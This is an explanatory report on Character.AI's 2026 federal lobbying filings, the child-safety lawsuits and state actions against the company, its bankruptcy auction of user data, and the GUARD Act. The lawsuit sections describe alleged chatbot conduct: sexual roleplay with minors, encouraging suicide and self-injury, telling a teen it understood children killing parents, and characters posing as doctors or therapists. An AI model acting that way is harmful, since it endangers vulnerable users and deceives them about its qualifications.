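# Character Technologies' federal lobbying disclosures and the child-safety fight over AI companions, 2024–2026

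## What must a company disclose when it lobbies the federal government?

Character Technologies, Inc., of Menlo Park, California, makes Character.AI, an app and website on which people create AI characters and chat with them. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, engineers who had worked on conversational AI at Google, founded the company in 2021 and released the product in September 2022, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The complaint is useful for names and dates, but its claims of harm need separate weighing because it opened a lawsuit against the company. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, according to the complaint. State attorneys general count 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). In October 2025 the company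 announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 the following month.

In August 2024 the company announced an agreement to license its large language model, the system that writes the characters' replies, to Google. The Kentucky Attorney General gives no price for the licence, but the news aggregator AiSeek put it at $2.7 billion in *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

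Earlier in 2026, Character Technologies had a law firm lobbying for it in Washington. Most of what the public can learn about that work comes from forms federal law required the firm to file, which are easy to misread without knowing the rules behind them.

### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA), in Title 2 of the U.S. Code (2021), requires paid lobbyists to register and then report their clients, money and issues. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House collect and publish the forms, and explain the rules in a joint manual, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The manual does not have the force of law. The US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the Act.

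Everything in the Act builds on the idea of a lobbying contact. The U.S. Code defines this as a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about one of four things:

- federal legislation, including proposals for it
- a federal rule, executive order, policy or position
- the running of a federal programme, including contracts and licences
- a nomination that needs Senate confirmation

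Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and senior political appointees at the agencies. Most career civil servants are not covered.

The statute then lists nineteen exceptions, several of which matter to a company under public scrutiny. Lobbying contacts do not include testimony before a congressional committee, written answers to an official's request for specific information, comments filed in a public proceeding, or responses to a subpoena. Conversations with an agency about an investigation it is conducting are also exempt. A company can therefore testify at a congressional hearing, or argue with a regulator for months about an investigation, without having to report either on a lobbying form.

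A lobbyist is someone who, over any three-month period, makes more than one lobbying contact for a paying client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities. These activities include the contacts themselves and any research, planning and preparation done with future contacts in mind. A lawyer who works ten hours for a client in three months, two of them on lobbying, meets the 20 percent threshold. An in-house policy director's only client is her employer, so she meets it only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of her job.

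Because one person must meet both tests to count as a lobbyist, a firm can do a fair amount of lobbying without employing one. The U.S. House of Representatives guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers on one account. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials, while the other spends 25 percent but talks to none. Neither meets both tests, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

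Even if somebody meets the definition, registration is required only above certain financial thresholds. An outside firm is exempt for a given client if its lobbying income from that client does not exceed $3,500 in a quarter and the firm does not expect it to. An organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt up to $16,000 of lobbying expenses in a quarter, including what it pays to outside firms. Both figures took effect on 1 January 2025 and hold until the next inflation adjustment on 1 January 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*. A company with no lobbyist on its own staff does not register, however much it spends on outside help. The outside firm files the forms as the registrant and names the company as its client. The filings on Character Technologies are of this kind.

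A lobbying registration, filed on a form called the LD-1, is due within 45 days of when a lobbyist is hired to make lobbying contacts or actually makes them, whichever comes first. The statute counts from the first contact, but the guidance counts from the second, because nobody is a lobbyist before then. A firm hired on 1 January has until 14 February. It must list the client's name and business, the general issue areas, the specific issues it expects to raise, and the names of its lobbyists. It must also name any other organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helps to direct it, and any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of the client.

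After that the registrant files a quarterly report, the LD-2, by 20 April, 20 July, 20 October and 20 January, or the next business day. It must file every quarter until it formally ends its registration, ticking the "no activity" box if it did no lobbying. Registrants and their individual lobbyists also report their political contributions twice a year on a separate form, the LD-203.

### The quarterly report, line by line

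After naming the registrant and client, the filer reports a dollar amount on the LD-2, and what that amount covers depends on the type of filer. A lobbying firm gives a good-faith estimate of its income from lobbying for the client that quarter, including costs it passes on and any amounts it has not yet billed. It leaves out fees for unrelated work, such as defending the client in court, so a law firm's LD-2 may show only a small part of what the client pays it.

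A company with its own lobbyists reports expenses instead. These include salaries, office overheads, payments to outside lobbying firms and the share of its trade-association dues that goes to lobbying. The company also counts the time of employees who are not lobbyists. If its chief executive flies to Washington to meet a covered official, it has to include the airfare and part of the executive's salary. Companies may choose to total their expenses under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which is broader in some respects and includes state and grassroots lobbying. Two companies' totals may therefore cover different activities, but a checkbox on each form shows which method the company used.

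Filers report only approximate amounts. For amounts below $5,000, the filer ticks a box and gives no figure. For larger amounts, starting at $5,000, the filer rounds to the nearest $10,000. The U.S. House of Representatives guidance gives the example of $5,700 of income, which is reported as $10,000. A reported $40,000 could be anything from $35,000 to just under $45,000. The figure covers the whole quarter and isn't split by issue, so nobody can work out from an LD-2 how much a client spent on a particular bill.

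The filer then picks a general issue area from a fixed list of codes (TAR for tariffs, TRD for other trade matters) and completes a separate block for each code it uses. Each block has a line for specific issues, which is usually the most informative part of the form and the part where practice varies most. The U.S. Code requires the filer to list the specific issues its lobbyists worked on, including, "to the maximum extent practicable", any bill numbers and particular executive branch actions.

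Under the guidance, this standard is fairly strict. Filers who lobbied on a bill have to give its number, but the number by itself is not enough, because a member of the public should be able to tell from the form alone what the client cared about. The guidance's model entry gives an appropriations bill's number and name, the relevant title, and the words "all provisions relating to environmental restoration". However, the phrase "maximum extent practicable" is in the statute, while the stricter reading is only in the guidance.

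When an entry describes a topic but gives no bill number, the natural reading is that the lobbyists discussed the topic in general, or discussed it before anyone had introduced a bill. They may also have discussed a particular bill whose number the firm left out. A reader cannot tell which from the form alone, and it would be a mistake to assume that the client lobbied on whichever bill was most prominent at the time.

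The filer then states which bodies its lobbyists contacted, choosing from a list that has the House, the Senate and the federal agencies, or checks a box if they contacted none. It then lists the lobbyists who were active on the issue. For each new name, the filer must give any covered government post the person held in the previous 20 years, such as a job on a senator's staff. It has to do this only once per client, so a lobbyist with no post listed in a later report may still have worked in government. The form also has lines for the interests of foreign entities and for lobbyists' convictions for offenses such as bribery and fraud.

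Anyone can search the forms on *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports*, the official search page. The Secretary and the Clerk check filings for accuracy and completeness, but the figures start out as the filer's own estimates. If a registrant ignores a written notice of a possible violation for 60 days, the two officials refer the case to the US Attorney. Under the U.S. Code, a knowing violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a "knowing and corrupt" violation can bring up to five years in prison.

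### Counting the same money twice

Adding up all the LD-2s that cover a company's lobbying can overstate its spending, because the expenses the company reports already include the fees its outside firms report as income. Suppose a company with two lobbyists of its own spends $120,000 on their salaries and overheads in one quarter and pays two outside firms $40,000 and $30,000. The company reports $190,000 in expenses, and the firms report their fees as income on their own LD-2s. Adding the three forms together gives $260,000, which counts the firms' $70,000 twice.

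If a company files its own reports, the right figure for its lobbying spending is its expense total alone. A company that has only outside lobbyists files no expense report, so the right figure is the sum of the income those firms report, give or take the rounding on each form.

### What the forms leave out

The largest omission from an LD-2 is the client's position. The form has no line for whether the lobbyists supported a bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed. Some filers volunteer this, but the statute doesn't require it. A company that fought a child-safety bill and a charity that campaigned for it could file the same words on the specific-issues line.

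The forms also omit the names of the officials contacted. "Senate" on an LD-2 might mean one phone call to a junior aide or twenty meetings with committee chairs. The forms give the quarter but no specific dates for these contacts.

The Act covers only contacts with federal officials, so it does not apply to state lobbying. A company that puts most of its effort into a California bill may report little in its federal filings or have none. The Act also excludes advertising that urges citizens to write to their representatives. In one example in the U.S. House of Representatives guidance, the cost of drawing up a lobbying plan counts as a lobbying expense, but the cost of placing the advertisements the plan calls for does not.

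Disclosure forms also reveal little about a company's lobbying through a trade association. The law treats the association, not its members, as the client. The form must name a member only if that member contributes more than $5,000 in the quarter and takes an active part in planning or supervising the lobbying. Even then, the association can usually leave the name off if its public website lists the member and the form gives the web address. In one example from the guidance, a member pays $1,000 a month and has an employee in the group that plans the association's strategy. The form does not have to name that member, because $3,000 a quarter is under the limit.

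Finally, a firm hired to track bills, draft amendments or plan a campaign does not have to register unless one of its own people makes contacts or expects to. If a company gets advice from one firm and sends another to meet officials, the database may list only the second as working for it. Once a firm is registered for a client, its pay for background work counts towards the income it reports, provided the work was meant to support contacts.

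## What did Character Technologies' filings report?

One law firm, Hogan Lovells, lobbied for Character Technologies in the first half of 2026 and reported $40,000 of income from the work in each quarter. The most detailed record is the firm's second-quarter report in the U.S. Senate's lobbying database (U.S. Senate, 2026). *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026), a Bloomberg Law article, gave the first-quarter figure. The only evidence of the registration itself is on Congress.wiki, a third-party site that republishes lobbying data. In April 2026 the site listed a single filing for the client, with no spending and the code "RR", which appears to stand for a registration.

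| Filing | Period | Income reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration (LD-1) | Effective 1 January 2026 | None | U.S. Senate; Congress.wiki |
| First-quarter report (LD-2) | January to March 2026 | $40,000 | Oprysko |
| Second-quarter report (LD-2) | April to June 2026 | $40,000 | U.S. Senate |
| Third-quarter report (LD-2) | July to September 2026 | Not found | |
| Termination report | | Not found | |

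The two figures add up to $80,000, but because of rounding the true total could be anywhere from $70,000 to just under $90,000. The identical quarterly figures suggest a flat monthly retainer of between about $11,700 and $15,000, but the second-quarter report does not list any terms.

Hogan Lovells' filings can look like the work of two firms because it changed its name during 2026, from Hogan Lovells US LLP at the start of the year to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader US LLP by July. The U.S. Senate database lists both names under the same registrant number, 18422. The client's name also varies: the firm entered it as "CHARACTER.AI" and Oprysko called it "Character AI Inc.", so a database search for "Character Technologies" may miss the filings.

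### The second-quarter report

Cybil Roehrenbeck, a partner at the firm, filed the report on 15 July 2026, five days before the deadline. It lists one issue area, Science/Technology, and its full description of the specific issues is "Issues concerning regulation of artificial intelligence technology". The firm reported contacts with the House and Senate but no federal agency. It named no bill and did not mention children, chatbots or companions anywhere on the form.

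The firm was supposed to describe the client's business but wrote "Artificial intelligence and technology issues", which is closer to a lobbying topic. A reader who didn't recognise the name could not tell that the client runs a chat app. The record also gives the client's principal place of business as Washington, D.C., probably through a clerical error, since the company is in Menlo Park.

The filings list no agency, but the company could still have been dealing with a regulator over an investigation, which would not count as lobbying.

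The firm also added no affiliated organisations or foreign entities. The quarterly form records only changes to these lists, so any names that were there from the start would be on the registration. The missing LD-1 matters mainly because it would show whether anyone besides Character Technologies was helping to pay for and direct the lobbying.

### The three lobbyists

All three lobbyists on the report used to work for Republicans in the House, and none of them lists a Senate job.

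Aaron Cutler has the most senior background. He was deputy policy director of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce from 2009 to 2013. He then advised House Majority Leader Eric Cantor on policy and outreach until 2014, when he also worked for the Natural Resources Committee. The Energy and Commerce post is the relevant one because that committee handles much of the House's consumer-protection and internet legislation.

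Roehrenbeck was legislative counsel to Representative Walter B. Jones from 2006 to 2010. She also listed a job with Representative J.C. Watts in 2002, which is further back than the 20 years the law requires her to disclose.

Tucker Williamson left Congress much more recently, in 2025. He started as a staff assistant in 2022, listed first with Representative Andrew Clyde and then with Representative Neal Dunn, a member of the Energy and Commerce Committee. He later became a legislative assistant in Dunn's office.

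The firm marked none of the three lobbyists as new, and Congress.wiki lists the same names for the earlier filing, so the team seems to have stayed the same between the registration and July. Their careers suggest whose offices they could most easily get into, but the report doesn't show whether they spoke to anyone on the Energy and Commerce Committee for this client.

### Filings that have not turned up

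The third-quarter report was due on 20 October 2026, eight days after the company's bankruptcy petition. The bankruptcy did not excuse the report, because the duty to file falls on the law firm and the quarter had ended before the petition. Other third-quarter disclosures were public by 21 October, when the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, analysed several of them in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

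Web searches have found neither that report nor a termination report. The second-quarter filing lists no termination date, so the registration was apparently still open in mid-July. It is unclear whether the firm kept lobbying through the summer.

The same searches, worded several ways, found no filing from 2024 or 2025 and no sign that the company had registered its own lobbyists. The searches did not query the official database directly, so such filings or registrations may still exist.

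Some independent evidence suggests that the company was new to lobbying. Oprysko listed it among the newcomers, drawing on a Bloomberg Government analysis that found more than 100 organisations hiring lobbyists for the first time. The client record's effective date of 1 January 2026 fits that, but it is weaker evidence because the record belongs to Hogan Lovells, and an earlier firm would have had its own. Congress.wiki shows only one filing, which is also weaker evidence because a filing under another version of the company's name could be on another page.

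Character Technologies probably had no registered federal lobbyist before 2026, though a search of the official database could show otherwise.

### How the spending compares

AI lobbying was growing fast when Character Technologies started lobbying. Washington firms earned more than $53 million from AI lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, according to Oprysko. The company accounted for less than 0.1% of that revenue.

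The fairest comparison is with what other companies paid outside firms in the same quarter. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) also gives company-wide totals for some of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Company | Paid to outside firms, Q1 2026 | Company-wide total, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $772,000 (AI-related) | Nearly $2.4 million |
| Coretsu | $610,000 | |
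| Anthropic | $490,000 | $1.6 million |
| OpenAI | $330,000 | $1 million |
| Character Technologies | $40,000 | No company report found |
| Lucid Bots | $30,000 | |

Anthropic paid outside firms about 12 times as much as Character Technologies did, and OpenAI paid them about eight times as much. Company size doesn't fully explain the differences. Coretsu, a little-known startup that sells AI tools to the government, paid five firms a total of $610,000. Its average of $122,000 per firm is three times what Hogan Lovells reported from Character Technologies. Lucid Bots, a drone manufacturer, is a closer match to Character Technologies, and it hired its firm only at the end of February.

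Anthropic's $1.6 million is an expense total that includes its own staff and overheads. The $40,000 excludes any time Character Technologies' staff spent on federal policy, so the 40-to-one ratio between the two figures could overstate the gap.

The gap widened in the second quarter. Anthropic's total rose to nearly $2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), while Hogan Lovells again reported $40,000 from Character Technologies.

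### What the issue line could mean

The phrase "regulation of artificial intelligence technology" could cover many bills. Members had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress by October 2026, according to a count by the American Action Forum, a nonprofit, that POGO cited.

Some filers are far more specific. Roskam's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers work for another client in 2025, uses the same Science/Technology code but lists about 20 measures by number, starting with the Kids Online Safety Act. Another filing in the U.S. Senate database, with Tyler Deaton as the lobbyist, also lists bills by number, including the Chips Security Act, the No Adversarial AI Act and the MATCH Act. Readers can look up these bills to see what was at stake for the client.

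The long list in Roskam's report for 2025 is less informative about that client's lobbying that year than its length suggests. Eight of the entries have 2023 or 2024 in their titles. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, as one did in January 2025, so much of the list was probably carried over from older reports.

The Hogan Lovells entry may mean that the company mostly wanted to keep up with events. Oprysko found that many first-time clients weren't focused on particular legislation. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told her that much of the work was companies "trying to understand what's coming and make sure they're not blindsided". A small, steady fee fits that description, as does the wording on Congress.wiki, which in April already listed the subject as regulation of artificial intelligence.

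But the work must have gone beyond monitoring, because the firm reported contacts with both chambers. Reading bills and writing memos to a client involves no contact with Congress, and the Act doesn't count a simple request for a bill's status as a contact. Somebody at the firm presumably talked to congressional offices about AI policy on the company's behalf.

The other reading is that those conversations concerned particular bills and the firm described them loosely. This is less likely if the firm closely followed the official guidance on bill numbers. The company had an obvious reason to care about specific legislation, because senators had introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, about two months before the registration took effect. But the filing doesn't connect the company to that bill or any other.

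The more likely explanation seems to be a modest retainer for following Congress and making some general contacts, but the evidence is thin. The first- or third-quarter report could change this conclusion if it names a bill.

### Lobbying fees in the bankruptcy papers

An LD-2 doesn't show whether the client paid, but bankruptcy papers might. A company in Chapter 11 has to file schedules of what it owes and to whom, and a statement covering payments to creditors in the 90 days before the petition. For Character Technologies that period began on 14 July 2026, the day before Hogan Lovells filed its second-quarter report.

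The company had not filed its schedules when it made an application to the court on 13 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It is unclear whether it has filed them since. The company said its creditor matrix, the mailing list for notices in the case, had more than 200 parties. A firm's presence on the list would not show how much it was owed.

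In the same application, the company blamed its difficulties partly on "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The last two words are unlikely to refer to its lobbying fees, which were small compared with its losses. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month as of August, according to court papers reported by the news site 404 Media and cited in Bot Mutiny. The $80,000 that Hogan Lovells reported for six months is about 1% of one month's loss. The company also spent $56.1 million on computing power from January to August, and at that rate a quarter's lobbying fee would have covered about four hours.

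A different law firm, Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, is guiding the company through the bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*. Its fees for that work are not lobbying costs. An entry for Hogan Lovells could combine lobbying fees with fees for other legal work the firm may have done for the company. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* directs readers to a website run by Stretto, the company's claims agent, for copies of the case documents. Any schedules should appear there under case number 26-11603.

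## What lawsuits and investigations did the company face as it lobbied?

Character Technologies' lobbying registration took effect on 1 January 2026. About a week later, the company announced settlements with five sets of plaintiffs who said its chatbots had harmed their children. Kentucky sued the company the day after the settlements became public, and Pennsylvania sued in May. No jury has heard any of these cases, so most claims about what the chatbots did to children remain allegations.

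### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia of Florida filed the first of the families' lawsuits in October 2024, in federal court in Orlando. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to characters on the app. Garcia alleged that one of them, based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, had drawn him into a sexual and romantic relationship, and that the app lacked adequate safeguards for a child who wrote about suicide.

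She sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her main claims were defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Treating the app as a defective product mattered because a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design, while the First Amendment makes it very hard to win damages for published words.

The company said it was heartbroken by the death and announced new safety measures, including a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line and a notice after an hour of chatting. In court it argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. It said that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes, even if the chatbot has no right to speak, and that courts had rejected earlier suits that blamed songs and games for deaths.

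In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She agreed that the company could raise its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed only one claim against the company, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

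The ruling was fairly limited. Conway did not decide that chatbot output is unprotected. She also made no finding about what caused Sewell's death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

The company then asked Conway to certify the speech question for an immediate appeal. A defendant normally must wait until a case ends to appeal this kind of ruling, unless the trial judge agrees that it depends on an important and disputed legal question. No appeals court had decided the question by the time the case settled, so other courts are free to disagree with Conway.

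Garcia's suit also led several states to investigate the company, and they identified "potential" violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### More families and a federal inquiry

Two Texas families sued in December 2024. One family said that after their autistic 17-year-old son complained about screen time limits, a chatbot told him it could understand why children kill their parents. The other said the app had exposed their daughter to sexual content from the age of nine. Neither child had died, so the families relied on a wider theory of harm than Garcia's.

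Three more suits followed in Colorado and New York in September 2025, the same month that Garcia and other parents testified to a Senate subcommittee. One suit concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, before Sewell Setzer's death.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry the same month. It ordered Character Technologies and six other companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits and made money from user engagement. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies' answers to them do not count as lobbying.

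### The end of open-ended chat for minors

After its 29 October 2025 announcement, the company limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then removed the feature for them in late November. It also said it would use new tools to estimate users' ages. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its peers' policies, as quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

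Minors could still use other parts of the app, including Stories, a new feature that let them choose characters and a scenario and steer the plot. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged that Stories could still depict explicit relationships and violence, and that children could get back into open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate.

The states also objected that nothing compelled the company to keep the restrictions. When it later went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The concern seems fair whatever one thinks of the ban, because the ban was company policy and a new owner short of revenue would have a reason to reconsider it.

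### The settlements

Court filings made public on 7 January 2026 showed that the company, its founders and Google had agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and the four others in Texas, Colorado and New York. The filings did not disclose the amounts, how the defendants would divide the cost, or whether the company had promised changes to the app.

The settlements ended the case that had gone furthest towards deciding whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for what the chatbot writes to a child. They included no public admission of liability and did not bind the states.

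### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, but not Google. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. Kentucky alleged that the company had engaged in unfair and deceptive practices under state law by marketing the app as harmless entertainment while its chatbots encouraged suicide and self-injury and exposed minors to sexual content, violence and drug use.

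Much of the complaint concerns what the founders knew. Both had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release, citing safety concerns among other reasons. The Kentucky Attorney General says they launched Character.AI in September 2022 without finishing safety work they had endorsed in a research paper that February. The complaint also quotes Shazeer telling an interviewer in 2023 that the plan was to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". The quotation is good evidence of haste but weaker evidence that Shazeer expected children to be hurt, since he was explaining why a startup could move faster than Google.

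Some of the complaint's evidence was also dated by the time Kentucky sued. The complaint supports its claims about sexual roleplay and substance abuse with a risk assessment that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, published in April 2025, seven months before the under-18 ban took effect. The state's claim that the app "lacks parental controls" is disputable too. Since March 2025 the company had offered parents a weekly email showing how much time their child spent on the app and with which characters. But the email did not show what was said, and the child had to set it up, so it gave parents little control.

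Other states took the company's own count of more than 21.6 million US accounts from Kentucky's complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). One person can have several accounts, so this is not a count of American users.

Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a character that posed as a doctor. Kentucky had raised a similar complaint about characters calling themselves psychologists and therapists. False credentials can mislead adults as well as children, so the under-18 ban did not resolve this complaint. The company usually argues that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so. In December 2024 it said it would warn users not to rely on characters with names like "therapist" or "doctor" for professional advice. One of the harder questions in the case is whether a warning is enough when the character itself claims to be qualified.

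### Why the company went bankrupt

When the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company also said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs.

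The accounts support this. Going by the totals that Bot Mutiny cited, the company spent about $7 million a month on computing and another $2.5 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026. Its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, so at 2026 costs it would have lost about $4 million even in its best month, before legal fees. Computing had cost even more in 2024, at $13.8 million a month.

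The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy without being its main cause. They may also have done damage beyond legal fees, such as by putting off investors, but the published figures don't measure that.

A bankruptcy petition automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. States can generally continue cases that enforce their consumer-protection laws, although they can't collect money judgments outside the bankruptcy. It is unclear whether the January settlements had been paid in full by October.

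### Disney's offer

When the company entered bankruptcy court, Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The company or a later owner could still use the technology and license it to others. Disney would also get certain legal claims belonging to the company. It would not get the app or any user data, including chat histories, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish article citing Reuters.

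In 2025 Disney demanded that Character Technologies remove Disney characters from its app, saying that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. But by the time of the bankruptcy, Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, Stenlund reported. The two companies signed a transition-services agreement on 18 September 2026, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy petition, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*.

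Disney's bid was a "stalking horse", an opening offer that sets a minimum price for an auction. Some state attorneys general objected that the process favoured Disney over other buyers, but Judge Brendan Shannon let it proceed. His order of 4 November set a bidding deadline of 24 November and an auction on 1 December.

### The fight over the chats

Disney's bid did not include the app or its users' conversations, which left them for someone else to buy. On 14 October, two days after the petition, 39 states and the District of Columbia had filed a notice that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. They did not oppose a sale at that point. But the 48-page form contract the company gave bidders left out all nine conditions the states had set, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

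On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

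The states, by then 41 plus the District of Columbia, formally objected on 23 November. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The files included IP addresses, conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The states asked the court to reject the terms and keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

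They also pointed to a line in the company's privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". If a bankrupt company's policy forbids transferring personal data, the bankruptcy code allows a sale that breaks the policy only after a privacy ombudsman is appointed and a court holds a hearing. The dispute may therefore depend on whether the policy allowed data to pass to a new owner along with the business.

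### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the app with a much higher bid than its first one, and Disney won its licence at the original price. The Character.AI Team announced the results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and The News International gave further details in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

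| Buyer | Winning bid | Would get | Would not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs | More than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash | Brand, website, apps, AI models, 58 server and infrastructure contracts, adults' accounts and chats | Accounts and data of under-18 users |
| Disney | $20 million | Non-exclusive, perpetual licence to certain intellectual property; certain company claims | The app, user accounts and chat histories |

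The News International also reported that an investment fund, Octave Fund I LLC, backed the winning bidder. The fund's name alone doesn't show whose money is in it.

The company denied that it was selling data "to a data buyer" and said user information would move with the app so that people could keep their accounts and characters. Leaving under-18 accounts out of the transfer probably meets only part of one of the states' main demands. The states also wanted protection for chats that users wrote as minors, and someone who was 16 in 2024 is an adult now. A child who signed up with a false birthdate may also count as an adult in the company's records. Sensitive chats by adults would still transfer.

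The two bids total about $45 million in cash. The company reported more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, so the sale is unlikely to pay all creditors in full. The company is also seeking to sell the assets free of existing claims. People with claims over past harm would then generally have to seek payment from the bankrupt company rather than the app's new owner.

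As of 5 December 2026 the court had not approved either sale. Judge Shannon is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around 31 December if he approves them.

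## Which bills threatened its business, and who is known to have lobbied on them?

The GUARD Act (S. 3062), a Senate bill that would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, was the most direct threat to Character Technologies in Congress. It grew partly out of testimony by parents who blamed chatbots for harm to their children. Several companies and groups reported lobbying on the bill, but the one detailed filing on Character Technologies lists no legislation. Neither the GUARD Act nor any of the main competing bills appears to have become law by 5 December 2026.

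### From the hearing to the bill

Megan Garcia, the first parent to sue the company, told her story at a Senate hearing in September 2025. Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide after using ChatGPT, also spoke, as did Mandi Furniss, a Texas mother who blames a chatbot for pushing her son towards self-harm. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, later said the GUARD Act resulted from bipartisan work that included this hearing (*Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, published by his office).

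Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill on 28 October 2025. Parents attended the launch, according to Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). ParentsSOS, which represents families affected by online harms, gave tentative support but wanted the bill to cover features that keep young people hooked, according to NBC News' *Senators announce bill that would ban AI chatbot companions for minors*.

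Character.AI then still accepted users as young as 13. The next day, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. The bill may have influenced the timing, but the lawsuits and the federal inquiry had already given the company reasons to act.

### What the GUARD Act would do

The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill before sending it to the full Senate. The revised *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a chatbot as a service or app that accepts open-ended input and generates responses that are "not fully predetermined". It excludes services that give only contextual replies and can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose.

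An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained personal relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also do at least one of these:

- persistently suggest affection for the user, or engage in interactions involving the user's emotional disclosures
- present a persistent persona or character and hold itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity

A company offering a companion would have to require accounts and check that every user is an adult. A birthdate typed in by the user would not be enough, and the company would have to repeat the checks periodically. On the day the Act took effect, the company would have to freeze all existing companion accounts until their owners passed the check. If the check found that someone was under 18, the company would have to block that person from all its companions, even if a parent consented.

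The disclosure rules cover all chatbots. Each would have to tell users at the start of every conversation that it is an AI system, and could not claim to be human when asked. It also could not present itself as a doctor, therapist or other licensed professional, and would have to remind users regularly that it doesn't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or shows them certain sexual material. A second crime would cover chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, self-injury or violence. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knew of the problem or recklessly disregarded it. The punishment would be a fine, not prison.

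The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties for breaches of the age-check, access and disclosure rules. State attorneys general could sue only for court orders, and the bill gives families no new right to sue.

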